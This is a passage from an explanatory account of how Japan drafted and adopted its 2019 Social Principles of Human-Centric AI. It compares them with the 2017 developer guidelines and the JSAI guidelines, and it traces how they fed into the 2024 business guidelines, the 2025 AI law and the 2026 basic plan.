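On 27 November 2018 the Nikkei newspaper reported on its front page that the principles would focus on making companies accountable for AI, and it mentioned legislation. Worried companies and others contacted the organisers. Sudoh opened the December session by denying that he, Kitano or the government had any such plan. He said that, like the OECD, they wanted to develop good practice without binding anybody.

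Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer on the council, concluded from the article that companies would read even a statement of ideals as a list of duties. Members then picked out several clauses that they thought too strict:

- **Explanation:** People were to receive a suitable explanation of how an AI system operates. Nakagawa doubted that anyone could provide one that people would understand, and feared that the clause would hold back development. Ohya proposed explaining how the people responsible make sure that the results are appropriate, and the February draft took this approach.
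- **Fairness:** Data had to be as complete and fair as possible. Urakawa said that most companies could then hardly build anything, since sensors miss readings and some people never wear the devices they receive. Yutaka Kidawara, whose institute works on speech recognition, asked whether he would have to cover every dialect.
- **Privacy:** Systems that use personal data had to ensure that the data was accurate and let the person concerned have a real say. Fukuoka thought that this could rule out some targeted advertising and went further than EU law. Ohya, who had helped to write it, replied that it was much weaker than EU law and that footnotes explained the limits. Kitano warned that nobody reads footnotes.

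The communications ministry had begun to weaken the requirement for explanation in 2016, when it proposed that developers should only have to *try* to make an AI's judgments explainable. The council weakened it further. The council's version is easier to comply with but less useful to someone who wants to know why a system refused them a loan, because evidence that a system usually gives good results does not explain a particular decision.

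The council also disagreed about how to refer to human rights, partly with foreign readers in mind. The secretariat had listed values, such as freedom and equality, that AI must not violate. Hori worried that a list would seem to permit violating everything else, so he referred instead to the rights that the constitution guarantees. Sudoh said this meant Japan's constitution. Kitano objected that the constitution is almost impossible to amend, so the principle might not keep up as ideas about rights developed. Ohya suggested "the constitution and international norms", which readers in each country could apply to their own constitution. Fukuoka preferred to mention only fundamental human rights, since a repressive country's constitution might not protect freedom of religion. Sudoh asked Hori and Fukuoka to help settle the wording later.

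The council was more cautious about weapons. In May Ataka had proposed a ban in principle on using AI in weapons. But in November, when Noriko Kondo, who ran a volunteer group on technology for older people, asked for a message about peace, Ataka said it would only restrict Japan while others did as they liked. Sudoh agreed, and Kondo called this a male way of thinking. Sudoh put the question aside because he thought it risky to include anything the G20 could not agree on. Kitano added that more accurate weapons might harm fewer civilians, and that arms control was handled in other forums.

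### Public comments and adoption

The public could comment on the draft from 15 January to 14 February 2019. Eight individuals sent 23 comments and ten organisations sent 92. Most of the organisations supported the principles overall. Members went through the main requests on 28 February, at what was expected to be their last meeting.

| Request | Who made it | Response on 28 February |
|---|---|---|
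| Demand less accuracy of a system that recommends novels than of one that predicts loan defaults | An unnamed organisation | Members accepted wording that varies the requirement with the importance and sensitivity of the data |
| Make the clause on explanation less prescriptive | Fujitsu and BSA, a software industry group | Members agreed to take a system's purpose into account, but kept the word "must" |
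| Provide for cases where AI raises the risk of harm to individuals | BSA | Members accepted it |
| Avoid the absolute statement that AI cannot always respond properly to rare events or attacks | Not named in the minutes | Members restored the original meaning, after one warned that a softer version would hide AI's weaknesses |
| Protect trade secrets when data crosses borders | An unnamed organisation | Members postponed it, because they had not discussed the subject |
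| Consider appointing officers for ethical and humane use in government | Salesforce and BSA | Officials noted it for future policy |

Companies did not get everything they wanted, but most of the changes they got gave them more flexibility. Nakagawa also warned against promising too much about the free flow of data across borders, because Japanese privacy law restricts transfers to countries with weaker protection.

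Officials had compared the Japanese text with the EU's draft and found the two broadly similar. Only the Japanese text had principles on fair competition and innovation, which the officials hoped to promote abroad as Japan's contribution. Both principles reflect the worry about industry that Kitano and Matsuo had raised in the first session.

The council, which began under a council on AI technology strategy, had meanwhile moved up within the government. In February 2019 the government dropped the word "review" from the council's name and placed it under the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a body of ministers chaired by the chief cabinet secretary. Officials said they wanted the principles to become the view of the whole government.

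The council left the remaining wording to Sudoh and Kitano, who were to collect members' views by email until about 7 March 2019. The final version was to go to a meeting on AI strategy in mid-March and then to the ministers' council for formal approval. The government adopted the principles that month.

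## What did the 2019 principles keep, change and leave out?

A council of ministers adopted the principles on 29 March 2019. The English version, the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, starts with three values and a description of the society Japan wants to become. It then sets out seven principles, followed by two short paragraphs about what developers should do. The communications ministry's 2017 text was entirely about developers.

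### Three values and seven principles

The values are dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Dignity means people use AI as a tool without depending on it too much, and nobody uses it to control human behaviour for the sake of efficiency. Diversity and inclusion means people with different backgrounds and values can pursue their own well-being. For sustainability, the council wanted AI to create new businesses, reduce social disparities and help with problems such as climate change.

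The values are meant to guide Society 5.0, the government's name for the technology-based, human-centred society it aims to build. To build it, Japan first has to become an AI-Ready Society, one that has changed its education, institutions and industry to benefit from AI. Everybody would learn enough about AI to use it in work and daily life, companies would base their strategies on it, and society would turn all its information into data that AI can analyse. People would also learn to recognise bias in data, which the council traced to statistics, social conditions and users with bad intentions.

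The seven principles are, in brief:

1. **Human-centric:** AI must not infringe fundamental human rights, and people decide for themselves how to use it.
2. **Education and literacy:** Everyone has an equal chance to learn about AI, from early childhood to old age.
3. **Privacy:** AI that uses personal data must not infringe anyone's freedom, dignity or equality.
4. **Security:** Society weighs the benefits of AI against its risks and promotes research on reducing them.
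5. **Fair competition:** No country or company may use a dominant position in AI to collect data unfairly.
6. **Fairness, accountability and transparency:** AI treats people without unjustified discrimination, and people receive suitable explanations about its use.
7. **Innovation:** Universities, companies and governments work together across borders, and the government reforms regulations that get in the way.

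### What happened to the nine principles of 2017

This table shows where the subject of each 2017 principle went.

| 2017 principle | Place in the 2019 text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | The description of the AI-Ready Society | Interoperability becomes a goal for health care, transport and other social systems |
| Transparency | Merged with fairness and accountability | Explanations cover when people use AI, where its data comes from and how they check its results |
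| Controllability | None | People decide how to use AI |
| Safety | Part of security | No mention of harm to life, body or property |
| Security | Its own principle | The task moves from developers to society |
| Privacy | Its own principle | Much longer, and covers use by the government |
| Ethics | The value of dignity and the human-centric principle | Respect for dignity becomes an aim for all of society |
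| User assistance | Part of the human-centric principle | Systems should be user-friendly so that nobody is left behind, but the line about offering users choices is gone |
| Accountability | Merged with fairness and transparency | "Appropriate accountability for the results", without saying whose |

The 2019 principles expanded most on privacy. In the ministry's summary, the 2017 version was one line about not infringing the privacy of users or third parties. The council explained that AI makes the problem worse because someone can use it to work out people's politics, finances and tastes quite accurately from records of what they do. It wanted individuals to have a real part in managing their own data, and stronger protection for sensitive information such as beliefs, medical history and criminal records.

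The 2019 principles dropped controllability. The word does not occur in the English text, and "control" occurs only in the warning about AI that controls people. This fits the drafting sessions, where members had rejected a clause on human intervention. The text still includes the rule that people "must judge and decide for themselves how to use" AI. That rule clearly covers the decision to switch a system on, but it does not require anyone to make sure that people can switch it off.

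The 2019 principles were also weak on safety. The council admitted that AI cannot always respond properly to rare events or deliberate attacks, and it left "society" to manage the risk. Somebody building a surgical robot would get more help from the 2017 principle, under which developers consider whether moving parts could hurt people or damage property. The council did add one useful idea on security, that society must not depend on a single type of AI or just a few.

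"Collaboration" means different things in the two texts. In 2017 it meant that AI systems could connect and work together, while in the 2019 principle of innovation it means that universities, research institutes and companies work together.

The 2019 principles on education, fair competition and innovation have no counterparts among the earlier nine. Under the education principle, policymakers and managers must understand AI accurately, and developers should study business models, social science and ethics as well as technology. Under the fair competition principle, AI should not concentrate wealth and social influence in a few hands. The innovation principle includes better methods for testing AI, shared computing resources and data that moves across borders.

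### Borrowing and resemblance

The 2019 text names neither of its main Japanese predecessors. Its footnotes cite the EU's expert group, a report from Stanford University and a book by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson. The evidence that it borrowed from the earlier Japanese documents therefore comes mostly from the council's instructions and minutes, and from a few shared phrases.

The link to the ministry's work is fairly strong. The council asked countries to share principles for developers in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework", and Tsuchiya describes the Japanese proposal at Takamatsu in almost the same words. Osamu Sudoh chaired both expert groups, so the similar wording is unlikely to be a coincidence. Both texts also aim for a human-centred society, but the G7 had used a similar phrase in between, so the council could have taken it from there. Respect for human dignity is even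 weaker evidence of a link, since it is a common idea in law and ethics.

The JSAI guidelines most resemble the 2019 principles in their treatment of fairness. Under Article 4, JSAI members acknowledge that AI may bring new inequality and discrimination, and they do their best to ensure that everyone can use it fairly and equally. The council also worried about new disparities, and it ruled out unjustified discrimination on grounds such as race, gender, nationality, age, political beliefs and religion. Koichi Hori and Arisa Ema, who wrote parts of the council's draft, may have carried the idea over, but the similarity may equally be a coincidence.

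The 2019 principles have no counterpart to the two most demanding points of Article 7, the duty to warn the public of dangers and the protection of people who report misuse. The closest passage, on governance, is about listening to people who find it hard to make themselves heard. That might help an engineer get a complaint heard, but it would not protect the engineer's job. The principles also have no counterpart to Article 9, on AI as a possible member of society, and the council called AI a tool.

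### From developers to society

The biggest change is in who has to act. The ministry's 2017 summary is a list of things developers should do, and the first eight JSAI articles are about what JSAI members do. The 2019 social principles are for society, "especially state legislative and administrative bodies".

The ministry had been moving in this direction too. In July 2018 its expert group, the Conference toward AI Network Society, published the *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018), reasoning that an AI system may keep changing as it learns during use, so people other than developers also have things to consider. But the ministry wrote a second set of principles for the people who use AI, while the council wrote principles for society first and left developers to write their own.

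In Part 4.2 of the 2019 text, the council says that developers and businesses that use AI should "establish and comply with" principles based on the three values and the seven social principles. It set no deadline or minimum content and named nobody to check the results.

The division is not strict. Some of the social principles, such as the one on education, also give developers tasks, and others apply to "each stakeholder". Several don't specify who is responsible. For example, explanations "should be given" and a mechanism "must be established" to ensure trust in AI.

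### A biased hiring system under the three texts

Suppose a software company sells a system that ranks job applicants. The system has learned from an employer's past decisions, which favoured men, and it ranks women lower than equally qualified men.

The 2017 draft guidelines apply to the software company. In Tsuchiya's summary, the company should pay attention to whether people can verify the system's inputs and outputs and explain its judgments. It should also respect human dignity and try to be accountable to stakeholders, who presumably include the rejected women. The one-line summaries do not mention discrimination, though the full draft adds comments to each principle. The employer counts as a user. It can expect help from the developer but has no duties of its own, even though its past decisions caused the bias and it chose to rely on the rankings.

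The JSAI guidelines apply to engineers who belong to the society. Members must develop AI systems without bias and verify the systems' performance and effects. If they find a problem, they must explain it truthfully and, if it is dangerous, warn the public. Colleagues who report misuse of a system should not suffer for it. The guidelines set no duties for software companies themselves or for employers.

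The 2019 principles also cover everyone else involved. The hiring system should not discriminate by gender. Applicants should be told that the employer uses AI, how it obtained and used the data, and what was done to ensure appropriate results. The employer's managers must understand AI well enough to use it properly, and legislators and officials should consider whether Japan's rules and institutions address the problem. The people who developed, supplied and used the system share responsibility "depending on the nature of the problem". The software company should also set its own principles and follow them.

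The 2019 text has more that applies to a rejected applicant than either of the other documents. But she would have more trouble finding out whom to complain to, because the software company and the employer could each say the other was responsible.

### Wider responsibility or weaker duties?

The hiring case supports the wider approach, because principles for developers alone would miss much of the problem. A developer can test for bias but cannot change the employer's habits, train its managers or amend employment law. The 2019 privacy principle also covers the government's own use of AI, which matters because the state has powers over people that companies do not.

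But people can easily neglect a responsibility they share with everyone. The 2019 principles replaced nine named subjects for developers with an invitation to write their own rules, and a company could write vague ones and comply with little effort. The council also left out controllability, so a company that followed the 2019 text closely might never ask whether anyone could stop its system.

The 2019 principles reduced developers' duties less than this suggests. The 2017 guidelines were a non-binding draft, mostly about what developers should pay attention to, and the 2019 wording, "comply with", is firmer than "pay attention to". The 2019 principles also did not withdraw the guidelines, so developers who wanted specific guidance could still turn to the ministry.

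The more serious weakness is in what the council asked of the state. It addressed the principles especially to lawmakers and officials, but it used "must" for "the government" in only one sentence, which is about regulatory reform to remove obstacles to AI. Lawmakers could follow that sentence fully and do nothing about biased hiring. The change therefore nominally widened responsibility but left other people to decide what anyone would have to do.

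### The merger of 2024

Japan's ministries did much of that work over the next five years. The communications ministry issued its guidelines for users in August 2019. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry followed with guidelines on how companies could put the principles into practice. These reached version 1.1 in January 2022, according to a timeline by one of the ministry's officials. In April 2024, after a month of public comments, the two ministries combined these texts and the 2017 draft guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business.

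The current version, 1.2, dates from 31 March 2026. *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, calls the 2019 principles the foundation and repeats their three values. It also describes the three merged guidelines as reference material for the rules that businesses were to write under part 4.2. The current document therefore combines the developers' guidelines with the social principles, taking its values from the Cabinet Office's text and most of its instructions from the ministries' texts.

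The new guidelines have ten common principles. These are the seven from 2019, except that fairness, accountability and transparency are separate again, and safety has its own principle, as in 2017. Each business is meant to carry out seven of the ten itself and pursue the other three (education, fair competition and innovation) together with society. The council had added those three in 2019.

Several things that the council had dropped or reduced are back in the main text, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）* (2026):

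- **Controllability** comes under safety. Businesses should ensure that humans can control AI, taking into account how serious and how likely the harm is. The Japanese verb is *kakuho suru* (to secure), as in the 2016 Takamatsu list, rather than the weaker verb of 2017.
- **User assistance** comes under the human-centric principle, and again includes information that helps users to make choices.
- **Interoperability** comes under innovation, where businesses should make sure that their systems can connect and work with others.
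- **Human dignity and individual autonomy**, the pair from the old ethics principle, appear together under the human-centric principle.

These guidelines are still soft law, but they make the hiring system easier to deal with because each company can tell which instructions apply to it. The software company should train the system on representative data and make sure someone checks it for unfair bias, while accepting that it cannot remove all bias. The employer should watch for bias in the data it enters. Both should consider bringing in human judgment at suitable points, and guard against people's tendency to trust automated systems too much.

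The texts that the ministries merged do not include the JSAI guidelines. Under the merged text, businesses should give outsiders a way to report wrong outputs where necessary, but this is much less than the protection that Article 7 of the JSAI guidelines gives people who discover and report misuse.

### The 2025 law and the texts made under it

Japan passed its first general AI law in May 2025, and it was fully in force by September. The law did not make the principles compulsory. According to a newsletter by One Asia Lawyers Group (2026), it has 28 articles and no penalties, and only one article really sets out how companies should behave. Under that article, companies should try to use AI actively and must cooperate with the government's measures. The government can also study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance. The firm warns clients not to ignore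 the law, because officials are reportedly considering naming companies in some cases.

According to the firm, the law's basic principles cover research strength and competitiveness, planning, transparency to prevent misuse, and international cooperation. The 2019 principles appear instead in documents that the law calls for. One of these is a guideline on the proper development and use of AI, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針* (2025). The AI Strategic Headquarters, a body of all cabinet ministers under the prime minister, adopted it on 19 December 2025. Its ten elements are based on the ideas of the 2019 principles and match the ten subjects of the business guidelines.

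This guideline keeps the wide reach of the 2019 principles, covering the national and local governments, research institutions, businesses and the public, but gives each group its own tasks. Each ministry must appoint somebody responsible for AI governance. Companies that supply AI should give users the information they need to use it properly, including warnings against unfair bias in hiring and staff evaluation. People make the final decision about the scope and conditions of AI's use, which is close to the 2019 rule. The guideline is not binding, but officials have been circulating it. In March 2026 the health ministry asked the Japan Hospital Association to pass it on to its members.

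The other document, the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), is a national plan that the Cabinet approved on 14 July 2026. Its first principle is to promote innovation while reducing risks, in order to realise the 2019 principles. Most of the plan is about getting Japan to use more AI, especially agents, which are systems that make plans, carry them out and correct them on their own. The plan acknowledges that agents can make it unclear who is responsible. It also returns to a subject the council left out in 2019 by calling for control functions in the design of AI systems.

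Some of the people are also the same. Sanae Takaichi, who handed out the Takamatsu list in 2016, spoke as prime minister at the headquarters meeting on the day the headquarters adopted the guideline. Yutaka Matsuo, who led the work on the JSAI guidelines, chaired the government's expert panel on AI strategy in April 2026, and Ema was a member.

The council said the government should revise the 2019 principles flexibly as technology and society changed. The government does not seem to have done so, since the December 2025 guideline and the July 2026 plan both cite the version of 29 March 2019. In the business guidelines, the ministries say the basic ideas remain valid despite rapid technical progress. That is plausible for values as general as dignity and sustainability, but less convincing for the rule that people decide how to use AI, because an AI agent makes many decisions after someone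 has chosen to use it. The ministries have dealt with such changes by updating the business guidelines instead, most recently in March 2025 and March 2026.
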